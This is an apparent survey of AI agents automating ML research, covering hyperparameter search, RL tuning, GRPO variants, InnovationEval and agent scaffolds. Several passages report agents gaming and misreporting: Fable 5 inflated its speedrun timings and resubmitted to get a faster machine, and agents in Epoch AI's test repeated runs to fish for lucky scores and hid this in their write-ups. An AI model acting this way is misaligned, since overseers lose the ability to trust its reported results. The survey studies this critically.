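Trying every combination of settings is impractical. With three values for each of the six settings, a full search would take 729 runs. Fang and colleagues' random-search runs averaged about 660 GPU-hours each, so 729 runs would take nearly half a million GPU-hours.

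### Search software on Karpathy's autoresearch

Engineers have long used software to search for good settings. Random search tries combinations at random, while Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results to choose the next combination. One common version of Bayesian optimisation, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), divides past trials into good and bad and proposes values more typical of the good trials. Another method, CMA-ES, samples combinations from a probability distribution around its current best guess, then moves and reshapes the distribution as results come in. None of these methods uses knowledge of what the settings mean.

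Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch gives the job to a language-model agent instead. The agent edits the script that pretrains a small language model for five minutes, and keeps the changes that lower the small model's error on unseen text. The error is measured in bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of text. *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* reports that the agent lowered it from 0.998 to 0.970 in one series of 126 experiments. The largest gain came from halving the batch size, which allowed more weight updates in the five minutes.

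*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares nine methods on this pretraining task. Each method had 24 hours of training on one GPU, enough for about 300 full trials, and the researchers repeated each search three times. The starting script scored about 0.991.

| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte (mean ± standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory |
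|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Any code | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models don't beat the classical methods even when they can edit the code. That is clearly true of Qwen3.5-27B, but Opus 4.6 and TPE differ by only 0.0002, far less than either varied between searches. Opus 4.6 also worked without tools, returning a complete new script each time, and it is now several generations old. People also gave TPE some help by choosing the allowed range for each of its 14 settings.

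Combining CMA-ES with Opus 4.6 worked best. CMA-ES proposed settings for every trial, and on 30% of trials the language model received the proposal and the current search state and could override the proposal. In an example with Qwen3.5, the model changed a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits GPUs better, and chose a type of attention that needs less memory. But when Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80% of the trials, the result worsened to 0.9902.

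Language models often search too narrowly. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), TPE and the model gpt-oss-120b each had 50 trials to find fast settings for small GPU programs. TPE did better on 14 of the 18 workloads, while the language model kept proposing values from a small part of the range.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports the opposite result for a pretraining run. Its language-model tuner reached 0.9780 bits per byte on its tenth trial, while TPE's best in 30 trials was 0.9808. But the comparison used one search per method, and when Ferreira and colleagues repeated their searches, the results varied by about as much as that gap. A language model can also look better than other methods because of where its search starts. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) finds that on tabular data, the language model's head start came from a good default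 configuration, which any search method could use. That can't explain the result in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, where both searches started from the same settings.

### Tuning reinforcement learning

Three hundred trials are practical at five minutes each, but not when each takes hundreds of GPU-hours. Fang and colleagues compared search methods for trials of this size, training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on four tasks. Random search ran eight full training runs per task, each with fixed settings. A Claude Code agent running Opus 4.6 could read the logs, stop a run and resume from any checkpoint with new settings. The researchers' own system, LLMZero, used Opus 4.5 in a fixed workflow that explored a tree of checkpoints.

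| Method | Chemistry | Biomedical questions | Music theory | General science | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 16.9 | 31.6 | 51.4 | 53.6 | 0 |
| Random search | 39.4 | 37.6 | 74.4 | 55.8 | 21,300 |
| Claude Code agent | 37.0 | 40.2 | 80.0 | 56.6 | 2,500 |
| LLMZero | 40.5 | 42.6 | 82.2 | 58.5 | 28,200 |

LLMZero had the best test score on every task, leading the Claude Code agent by 1.9 to 3.5 points. With 500 test questions per task, chance alone moves each score by about two points. The agent beat random search on three of the four tasks with about 12% of random search's GPU time, which is arguably the more useful result. That saved nearly 19,000 GPU-hours, which even at a dollar an hour would be worth several times the agent's $3,545 in model fees. LLMZero's model fees were $48.

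The music-theory run shows how LLMZero adjusts settings. After the first stage, the model scored 70.0% on the validation questions. LLMZero then lowered the learning rate, doubled the KL weight and narrowed the clipping range, and the score fell to 67.2%. In the logs, the score was flat, gradients were small but steady, and fewer updates reached the clipping limit. LLMZero concluded that the new settings were too restrictive and reversed most of them, which raised the score to 83.0%. It then tightened them again and allowed longer responses, and the score rose to 87.0%.

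Random search could not change settings partway through a run, so the comparison partly measures the value of being able to. When Fang and colleagues limited LLMZero to one stage, it scored 72.8% on music theory, slightly below random search. Population-based training would be a fairer comparison. It trains many copies at once, drops the weakest and randomly alters the settings of the rest. The researchers didn't test it because even eight copies would have needed 256 GPUs at the same time.

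Reading the logs did help the agent. In a smaller experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, LLMZero reached 61.5% with full logs and 49.5% when it could see only the reward. Replacing Opus 4.8 with the weaker Haiku 4.5 lowered the score to 39.5%, below the 44.0% that default settings achieved without search.

When even eight runs are too many, researchers often tune a small model and adapt the settings for a large one. In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to do this, with one to five trials per task. They measured regret on a scale from 0 for the best configuration to 1 for the worst. Across pretraining, GRPO and two other tasks, training cut Qwen3-4B's average regret from 0.247 to 0.035. In one pretraining example, the untrained model chose the highest learning rate available for a larger model, while the trained one had learned that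 larger models usually need lower rates. The method depends on many earlier results, and Guo and colleagues drew on more than a million GPU-hours of experiments.

### How many experiments improve the model

Gao and colleagues counted how often each training iteration beat the agent's best score so far on PostTrainBench. The runs consisted mostly of supervised fine-tuning.

| Agent's model | Iterations per task | Improved the best score | Expected if order were random | Final score |
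|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20.9 | 19.11% | 17% | 26.21 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.6 | 20.69% | 19% | 27.80 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.0 | 40.71% | 46% | 29.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 7.2 | 48.51% | 36% | 36.36 |

The fourth column is a rough check on the third. If an agent's results came in random order, the second would beat the first half the time, the third would be the best so far a third of the time, and so on. In $n$ iterations, the expected number of new bests, counting the first result, is

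$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n$$

The random-order figure is 2.28 for five iterations, or 46% of them, and 3.65 for 21 iterations, or 17%. An agent that runs more experiments will therefore usually have a lower success rate, even if its ideas are just as good. This accounts for most of the gap between GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2. Of the four agents, only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash clearly beat the random-order figure, which suggests that it learned more from its earlier results.

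The measure also doesn't account for the size of each improvement or how much of the budget it used. GPT-5.4 improved its best score about four times per task and GLM-5.2 only twice, yet GLM-5.2 finished higher. Many of GPT-5.4's iterations were small trials that used much less of the budget than a full training run. A failed trial can also be useful if it rules out a bad idea. In addition, the two GPT models ran at medium reasoning effort, while the other two agents ran at maximum effort.

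### Time limits and reasoning effort

More time helps some agents more than others. When Rank and colleagues varied the time limit in PostTrainBench, agents scored about 10–12% on average after one hour, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten hours. The researchers dropped 20-hour tests because agents often stopped early.

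Higher reasoning effort had mixed effects. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 15.5% at low effort, 19.7% at medium and 17.2% at high. High effort used almost twice as many tokens as medium, so the scaffold had to condense the agent's history more often, which Rank and colleagues think hurt the results. GPT-5.3 Codex improved from 13.8% at medium effort to 17.8% at high, but it used 2.8 times as many tokens and worked for an average of 99 minutes instead of 53. The extra time may explain some of the gain.

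Within each scaffold, agents that worked longer tended to score higher. This doesn't prove that forcing an agent to continue would help, since better agents may find more things worth trying. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) identifies early stopping as one of three common kinds of waste, along with rediscovering known bugs and persisting with dead ends. It proposes control software that makes the agent spend the remaining budget on structured tuning.

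### Tuning a schedule or changing the method

An agent can use its whole experiment budget on tuning and miss a better method. The difference between tuning and finding a better method shows up in the CIFAR-10 speedrun, a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one A100 GPU. The contest doesn't involve language models or reinforcement learning, but results are easy to measure and people have already worked hard on it.

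Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 each made five attempts, with 100 million tokens per attempt. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record of 1.98 seconds. Starting from an older, slower solution, they cut its measured time by about 23%, mostly by reducing the number of passes through the images from 10.5 to between 9 and 9.75. The testers had padded the schedule so that the starting code would reliably reach 94%, so some of this gain came from removing that padding.

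Fable 5 changed the method by training first on images shrunk to 24×24 pixels, then on 28×28, and on the full 32×32 only at the end. The early steps took much less compute, and the best time fell to 1.828 seconds, 7.6% below the record. The technique was already common in training on larger images, but none of the public speedrun solutions used it. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 considered the idea but never tested it. In one run, Opus 4.8 wrongly assumed that the existing solution already included it.

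Fable 5's measured improvement was 22%, but only 7.6% was real. The rest came from tricks such as doing work before the clock started and letting the GPU cool down between trials. In one run, it spent about 60 rounds resubmitting its solution to try to get a faster machine.

### The best of many noisy runs

Resubmitting the same code until it gets a good time is an extreme case of a problem that affects every search. Suppose an agent tries 20 settings that all produce a model with a true accuracy of 50%, and it tests each model on a separate set of 200 questions. Chance moves each score by about 3.5 points:

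$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{200}}\approx0.035$$

If all 20 settings have a true accuracy of 50%, the highest of their measured scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above that, or 56.6%. The agent will appear to have gained 6.6 points, but the winning setting would score about 50% on new questions. If one setting were three points better than the rest, it would come first only about one time in five.

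Something similar happened in Fang and colleagues' grid search, which tried a fixed set of learning rates and LoRA sizes. Of the eight runs on the general-science task, the one with the highest validation score (65.0%) had the lowest test score (53.0%). The other seven scored between 55.1% and 58.0% on the test.

An agent can reduce this risk by retraining its best few settings with different random seeds and comparing them on new questions. With 1,000 questions, chance moves each score by about 1.6 points instead of 3.5. The repeat runs use part of the budget, but in the 20-setting example they would show that the 6.6-point gain wasn't real.

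## Inventing new training algorithms

Agents can find changes to GRPO that beat the standard version on a small model, at least when people build software that makes them test dozens or hundreds of ideas. They have done much worse at matching new human research. When Epoch AI asked two strong models to invent a training method as good as one they had never seen, the better model achieved 15% of that method's gain.

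### What counts as a new algorithm

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tuning from algorithm design. Tuning changes numbers that the training algorithm takes as given, while algorithm design changes the algorithm itself, for example its loss, its update rule or the signal it learns from. A one-line change counts as algorithm design if it replaces the learning rule, while a thousand-line clean-up that leaves the algorithm unchanged does not.

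Changing how GRPO calculates advantages is an algorithmic change, while doubling its group size from 8 to 16 is tuning. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an automated search that produced one such algorithmic change, validity masking. Validity masking calculates the group's mean and standard deviation only from rollouts in the required format.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong but well-formed answer earns 0, and a malformed one earns −1. A group of four might look like this:

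| Rollout | Reward | GRPO advantage | Advantage with validity masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed, correct | 1 | +1.51 | +1 |
| Well-formed, wrong | 0 | +0.30 | −1 |
| Malformed | −1 | −0.90 | Below −1 |
| Malformed | −1 | −0.90 | Below −1 |

The two malformed rollouts pull the group's mean down to −0.25, so GRPO treats the wrong answer as better than average and makes it more likely. Changing the learning rate or the group size would not correct this. Masking the malformed rollouts leaves the two well-formed ones, whose mean is 0.5, so the wrong answer gets a negative advantage.

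An algorithm can be new to a codebase without being new to the field. Most of the successes below are of this kind.

### Searches that beat GRPO

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that tests research ideas automatically. A language model wrote a short idea, a model turned it into a change to an existing GRPO trainer, and software ran the new code on a GPU and returned the trained model's accuracy. Each run trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems for a fixed time. The language model wrote 50 ideas per round. Some combined earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline, and the rest had to differ from ideas already tried.

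The standard GRPO code reached 48.0%. The best idea, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 69.4%. It simplified GRPO by removing the clipping and the ratio $\rho_i$, which leaves an update in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-\mu)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x)$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward. This is the basic policy gradient, which is older than both GRPO and PPO. Sonnet found that it worked better in this set-up and then tuned the settings around it.

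Si and colleagues had a language model classify each idea as tuning, which only changes options the code already has, or algorithmic, which needs new code.

| Model writing the ideas | Algorithmic share | Average algorithmic idea | Best algorithmic idea | Best tuning idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.9% | 45.0% | 67.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.3% | 46.5% | 61.6% | 50.4% |
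| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 44.5% | 60.0% | 50.2% |

The average algorithmic idea made the trainer worse, so the gains came from testing 500 ideas per model and keeping the best. The winning idea, which scored 69.4%, also counts as tuning under this definition.

A gain of 21 points is too large to be luck, but the baseline was easy to beat. The same task was an assignment in a Stanford course, where the best student reached 68.8%. A second experiment, on the time needed to pretrain a small model, is a better comparison with experts. The search cut the time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, while the human record on a public leaderboard for the same task was 2.1 minutes.

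Si and colleagues also tried to train a model to propose better ideas, using GRPO with each idea's test result as its reward. The average result improved but the best did not. In the pretraining task, two simple changes made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start of training and 119 of 128 at the end. The model had learned to propose simple ideas that reliably ran, which is a poor strategy when only the best idea matters.

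Xia and colleagues made their search more selective. Their system, POISE, uses Gemini 3 Pro to propose a variant of GRPO, write the code, check that the code matches the proposal, train a model and write an analysis of the result. Later proposals draw on these records. The hyperparameters stay fixed, so improvements can't come from tuning the learning rate. POISE tested 63 variants on the same Qwen model, and the best, which uses validity masking, raised a weighted average over six mathematics tests from 47.8 to 52.5.

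Five problems on AIME 2025 account for 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained. The score on that benchmark, which has a weight of 0.2, rose from 26.7% to 43.3%, or from 8 to 13 of the 30 problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was right. POISE also used the weighted average to guide its search, so some of the gain is probably luck from picking the best of 63 candidates. Solving just two more AIME problems raises the average by 1.3 points.

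The explanation for the gain also needs care. Xia and colleagues credit part of it to "analytic-variance scaling", an earlier step in the search that scored 50.9. This step divides by a standard deviation calculated from the mean of the squared rewards. But for any set of rewards,

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i r_i^2-\mu^2=\frac{1}{G}\sum_i(r_i-\mu)^2$$

and the right-hand side is the variance that GRPO already uses. Compared with GRPO, the step's real changes were a minimum value for the standard deviation, a stricter format penalty and a smaller bonus for varied output. The paper does say that the gain reflects several changes together, and that its explanations are hypotheses. An agent can evidently find a change that helps and give the wrong reason for it.

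POISE made good use of failed variants. The winning variant descended from one that scored 44.2, below GRPO, and a search that kept only the top scorers would have discarded that ancestor. When the researchers asked in plain language for shorter answers without a loss of accuracy, POISE also found a variant that cut the average length by 29% and still scored 51.7.

Neither project shows that its discoveries transfer. Both used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained it on mathematics. Si and colleagues did not test their best ideas on larger models or other data, and Xia and colleagues say that transfer to tasks such as coding and tool use has not yet been established.

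### When agents can change anything

In these two searches, software told the model when to propose an idea and ran the tests. Chi and colleagues let the agent decide when to propose and test ideas. Each of their ten tasks starts with the code from a research project, and the agent has four hours on one GPU to improve the training algorithm. It can check its ideas on a quick test but never sees the final one. Software then runs the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and compares the result with the original code's result under the same conditions. Only the code carries over, so the agent can't submit a model it has already trained.

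Five of the tasks are familiar kinds of language-model training: SFT, multi-turn reinforcement learning, distillation, reward modelling and preference training. The others include pruning (removing weights from a finished model), making a model forget selected facts, and training an image generator.

The tasks use different measures, so the researchers convert each result to a common scale. For a measure such as accuracy, where higher is better, a result $x$ above the original code's result $x_b$ gets

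$$s=0.1+0.9\,\frac{x-x_b}{x^*-x_b}$$

where $x^*$ is the best possible value. Matching the original code earns 0.1, a perfect result earns 1, and worse results fall between 0 and 0.1. In the preference-training task, Claude Opus 5 raised accuracy on an instruction-following test from 42.4% to 62.2%. That is 34% of the way to 100%, so it scored 0.41.

The average score across 29 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort was 0.166. Opus 5 had the highest average, 0.250. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent scored below 0.1, which means it made the code worse or produced no usable model. These averages look lower than they should because a perfect score is impossible on some tasks. For pruning, for instance, it would require a model that predicts every word of its test text with certainty.

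A separate language model classified what each submission had changed. Of the 263 with a classifiable change, 141 changed only how the training ran, such as its length, hyperparameters or choice of checkpoint, and averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model learned, through the loss, the supervision, the update rule or the data, and averaged 0.226.

Changing the algorithm may not have caused the higher scores. Chi and colleagues point out that stronger systems made such changes more often. One task, multi-turn reinforcement learning, also accounts for nearly half of the gap. Excluding it, the averages are 0.182 with such changes and 0.128 without them.

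In that task, the target model plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The original code trained the model with GRPO, and it solved 17% of the test puzzles. Five of the 29 combinations solved all of them. Those five first taught the model by imitation: they generated many puzzles, labelled each step with the best move and fine-tuned the model on those moves. This was a sensible choice because a program can solve small Sokoban puzzles exactly, but it wouldn't work for a task where nobody can calculate the right move, which is the problem reinforcement learning is meant to solve.

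The agents had little success where the original method already suited the task. In distillation, only five of the 29 combinations beat the original code, by at most 1.3 percentage points. In SFT, two combinations did, by at most 1.1 points.

Higher reasoning effort led agents to change the algorithm more often. The share of submissions that did so rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest, while the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Part of the score increase came from fewer zero scores, since 12 of the 19 attempts that scored zero used the two lowest settings.

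### Epoch AI's test against a new human method

An agent can sometimes beat an existing codebase with little more than a well-known technique. Epoch AI set a harder standard with InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The agent has to invent a post-training method that improves on a strong baseline by as much as a recent human method does, without having seen that method.

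The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). SDPO addresses a weakness in GRPO, which learns from a single number per attempt even when the environment also returns an error message showing what went wrong. In SDPO, the target model makes an attempt, then acts as its own teacher with the feedback added to its prompt. The teacher recalculates the probability of each next token in the attempt, and training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards these. If a program crashes because it divides by zero, this can direct most of the correction to the faulty line, whereas GRPO would make every token in the program less likely. *Test-Time Self-Distillation* uses SDPO to let a model keep learning from its failed attempts at a single hard problem.

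GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods rather than inventing a new one. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

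Both agents overstated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 called its repeat runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and only for some measures. Sol left its repeat runs out of its write-up. Both agents described their new mechanisms at length, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A person would have to check every result before using it, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the research.

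Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so their runs could only test whether an agent can implement a method it already knows. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate run, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

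### Research questions without a score to raise

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Unlike the agents described so far, it had no metric to improve. Instead, the researchers who wrote those papers graded its answers as they would a conference submission. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees and a separate allowance for GPUs.

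Neither question was about reinforcement learning, so the results are evidence about research ability in general. One was about how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. It involved fine-tuning, so it is fairly close to post-training. The other, which is much further from post-training, was how to detect when new data no longer resembles the data that a model for tables has learned from.

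The agent did the engineering without help. It repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most researchers surveyed beforehand had expected it to get stuck on errors. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

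The agent started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. In the personas project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Automated reviewers found many of the faults the authors later criticised. The agent ran some of the follow-up experiments the reviewers asked for, but otherwise it mostly added caveats and narrowed its claims. It never rethought its basic choice of data and methods. It also spent less than half of its model budget on each project.

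The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Two questions are also a very small sample. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold, nearly all the same failures appeared, so the model and scaffold probably don't fully explain them. They found no significant reward hacking. The agent abandoned its more attractive claims when the evidence went against them, unlike the agents in Epoch AI's test, which were trying to raise a score.

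### Ideas, judgement, budget or the test

A lack of ideas explains only part of these results. Several ideas from Si and colleagues' search closely resembled papers from the previous three months, though the models could not search the literature. Fable 5 also fell short of SDPO even when given the whole idea.

The more serious weakness seems to be judging what a failed experiment means. A new method often fails at first because of a bug, a bad setting or a test that is too small. After several bad results, Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that was known to work, much as Opus 4.8 dropped its best hypotheses. POISE avoided this partly because its selection rule could return to a low-scoring variant whose descendants looked promising.

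Budget mattered less for agents that managed their own time. In Chi and colleagues' tests, Opus 5 came first at a median cost of $181 for the ten tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol came second at $434. More trials do help when something makes the agent use them. The two searches that beat GRPO tested 500 and 63 ideas, but people had written the software that kept the searches going and recorded their findings.

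The tests also make agents look somewhat worse than they are. SDPO is a published success, and most human ideas for new training methods fail too. InnovationEval would be easier to interpret if several human researchers had started from the same baseline with the same 3,000 GPU-hours. Some would probably have found nothing. The inflated write-ups and the failure to reproduce a known method are still better evidence of a real limitation than the 15% figure.

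Owen and Bye plan to expand and repeat the test. They will need a new human-invented method each time, because a model trained on descriptions of the method could reproduce it without inventing it.

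## Human know-how supplied through scaffolds, skills and training

An agent can finish a post-training run without human help and still depend heavily on earlier human engineering. Engineers write the scaffold that runs its commands and manages its memory. They may also give it skills, which are written instructions for recurring jobs such as preparing data. They can also train the agent's own model on records of good post-training work, so that it needs less instruction. Scaffolds, skills and training have each raised some agents' scores on PostTrainBench by at least seven points.

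### The same model in different scaffolds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each supply a scaffold for their own models (Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI). OpenCode is an open-source scaffold that works with models from many companies.

Rank and colleagues ran three models both ways on PostTrainBench, where untrained models score 7.5%.

| Agent's model | Company's own scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
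| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7 ± 2.5 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 ± 2.4 | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 ± 4.5 | 17.3 |

The middle column gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs, while each OpenCode score comes from one. The 12-point gap for GPT-5.1 Codex Max is far too large to be due to chance. In OpenCode, that agent barely improved its target models overall, and it lowered their HumanEval score from 12.8% untrained to 5.8%. Gemini's smaller gap could be due to chance.

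The scaffold made no difference to Opus 4.5's average score, and Rank and colleagues suspect that Claude Code's good results come more from the model than from the software around it. A good scaffold also can't make up for a weak agent. Qwen3 Max scored 7.4% in Claude Code, and many of its runs ended within three hours without producing a usable model.

*RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, tested Kimi K3 in six scaffolds, giving it 12 hours to train Qwen3-4B-Base for each of PostTrainBench's seven targets. The average score ranged from 30.75 to 54.49 depending on the scaffold, compared with 28.06 for the untrained model. Claude Code and Codex were almost level, at 43.68 and 43.26. These scores aren't comparable with the official ones. The untrained model scored 64% on function calling here but scores zero in PostTrainBench's own format.

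The top score came from the researchers' own system, in which some agents run experiments and others review the evidence. All of them work through a fixed set of recorded operations for handling data, training and testing. Adding these operations to Claude Code raised its average score to 51.25, but Codex stayed at 43.53. The share of submissions that broke the rules fell in both, from 8.2% to 4.7% in Claude Code and from 32.9% to 10.5% in Codex. Restricting an agent's actions can therefore make its results more trustworthy even when its score doesn't improve.

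### AutoTrainess and its written skills

The scaffolds from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are for general programming. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) adds instructions specifically for post-training, to save the agent from working out each procedure itself. The agent first tests the untrained model, then repeats a cycle with a skill for each step:

- **Planning.** The agent names the main problem in the previous results, chooses one objective and states what would count as success.
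- **Data.** It reads the benchmark's evaluation script, builds examples in the same format and compares several of them with real test prompts. If the examples are faulty it rebuilds them, and if the source is unsuitable it chooses another.
- **Training.** It must use one training library, LlamaFactory, and update all the weights in supervised fine-tuning. It does a short trial run before a long one. Reinforcement learning is allowed only when recent results justify it.
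- **Evaluation.** It runs the benchmark's real test, saves 15 random answers for inspection and classifies the main failures as problems of data, training or formatting.
- **Logging.** It records the settings, result, likely cause and next step, so that later decisions don't rely on its memory of a long session.

The main instruction file also tries to keep agents from stopping too early, one of their most common weaknesses on PostTrainBench. The agent may not stop unless someone has set a target score.

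Some of the advice is questionable. It lets the agent choose between checkpoints after testing them on only 32 questions or 5% of the benchmark, whichever is larger. For a model that is right half the time, chance alone typically shifts a 32-question score by nearly nine percentage points.

The skills helped both models that Yu and colleagues tested.

| Agent's model and scaffold | Without skills | With skills |
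|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.21 | 26.94 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.71 | 23.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.13 | 19.58 |

Adding the skills to OpenCode raised GPT-5.4's score about as much as switching to Codex did. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the weaker agent, gained twice as much from the skills. GPQA contributed the most to its gain, with its average there rising from 14.3% to 24.5%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the skills mostly helped this agent fix the answer format. Its overall score with the skills is only slightly above the 18.1% that base models reach with a few examples in the prompt.

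DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed to improve three of the four base models even on function calling, the easiest target for most agents. GPT-5.4, running in Codex with the same skills, averaged 96.75% on function calling, so written advice evidently works only if the agent can carry it out.

Yu and colleagues then removed one part at a time, using GPT-5.4 in Codex to train Qwen3-4B.

| Skills removed | Score | Training commands that failed | Evaluation commands that failed |
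|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| Data | 29.1 | 12.7% | 7.0% |
| Training | 20.2 | 6.7% | 12.0% |
| Evaluation | 24.0 | 6.6% | 22.8% |
| Planning and logging | 24.1 | 3.2% | 19.6% |
| All | 26.7 | – | – |

Without the training skill, the score dropped by 12.4 points, although training commands failed no more often. Yu and colleagues think this skill mainly standardises where the agent saves its models, so the evaluation step can find and load them. Without the planning and logging skills, the agent lost track of which model it was testing and which fixes it had already made.

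Three of the incomplete sets did worse than no skills at all. This may be because each skill relies on files and decisions from the others, so an agent missing some of them follows instructions that no longer fit together. However, the experiment covers only one target model, and some of these differences could be noise.

The skills did little to make the agent try new approaches. It continued from its best checkpoint 322 times and restarted from the base model only 133 times. Preference training improved the score in one of 35 attempts. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes the same pattern in other agents, which carry out training reliably but settle on a default strategy and then only refine it.

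AutoTrainess also did badly in Du and colleagues' comparison, where it averaged 30.75 with Kimi K3, the lowest of the six scaffolds and 13 points below plain Claude Code. Du and colleagues developed a competing system, but the poor result has a plausible explanation other than bias. AutoTrainess forbids the agent to use remote models to create training data, while Du and colleagues let agents call two such models. If they left the ban in place, the agent using AutoTrainess could not get training data from these models, while the others could. Rules that prevent a weak agent from making mistakes may also limit what a stronger one can do.

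### RSI-Dojo and training on good examples

Gao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AutoTrainess, wanted an agent that knows how to post-train a model without so much written guidance. They needed many practice tasks for this, and built them from published research:

1. Software searched three years of papers from seven machine-learning and language conferences for new datasets, and added tasks from an evaluation platform called InspectAI. An agent screened them and kept 547 candidates.
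2. An agent found each dataset and its scoring method, installed the required software and checked that the evaluation ran. This left 315 working tasks, each with 50 to 300 examples.
3. Filters removed tasks with unstable scores and tasks that didn't separate a strong model from a weak one. GPT-5-mini had to beat Qwen3-4B-Base by at least ten percentage points.

The remaining 281 tasks make up RSI-Dojo. Gao and colleagues had strong models attempt them using the AutoTrainess skills, with up to five hours per attempt. Many attempts were poor examples to learn from, so the researchers identified recurring faults and wrote extra guidance to prevent them. They compared 100 randomly chosen attempts from before and after they added this guidance.

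| Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model doesn't stop generating properly | 23 | 14 |
| More than 90% of the training data is synthetic | 22 | 18 |
| Too little training data | 22 | 3 |
| No final model submitted | 4 | 0 |

Only the drop from 22 to 3 is clearly larger than chance could produce. An agent can follow the instruction to use more data simply by loading more. The stopping fault was harder to eliminate, even though the guidance told agents to check the relevant setting. Overall, the share of attempts worth keeping rose from 42% to 56%.

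A behaviour filter then removed attempts that contained known faults or cheating, and an outcome filter removed attempts that failed to improve the target model. The researchers split the remaining 324 sessions into 1,240 shorter examples and used these for supervised fine-tuning of two agent models.

| Agent's model | PostTrainBench before | PostTrainBench after | Targets improved before | Targets improved after |
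|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.72 | 16.46 | 1 of 28 | 15 of 28 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.08 | 29.95 | 11 of 28 | 26 of 28 |

The larger model gained nearly 17 points and scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 (27.80) and GLM-5.2 (29.52) in the same set-up. Much of the gain came from completing training runs more reliably. Before the extra training, it completed a valid run for only 15 of the 28 combinations, and it often failed on the others because its scripts didn't work. Afterwards it completed a valid run for all 28.

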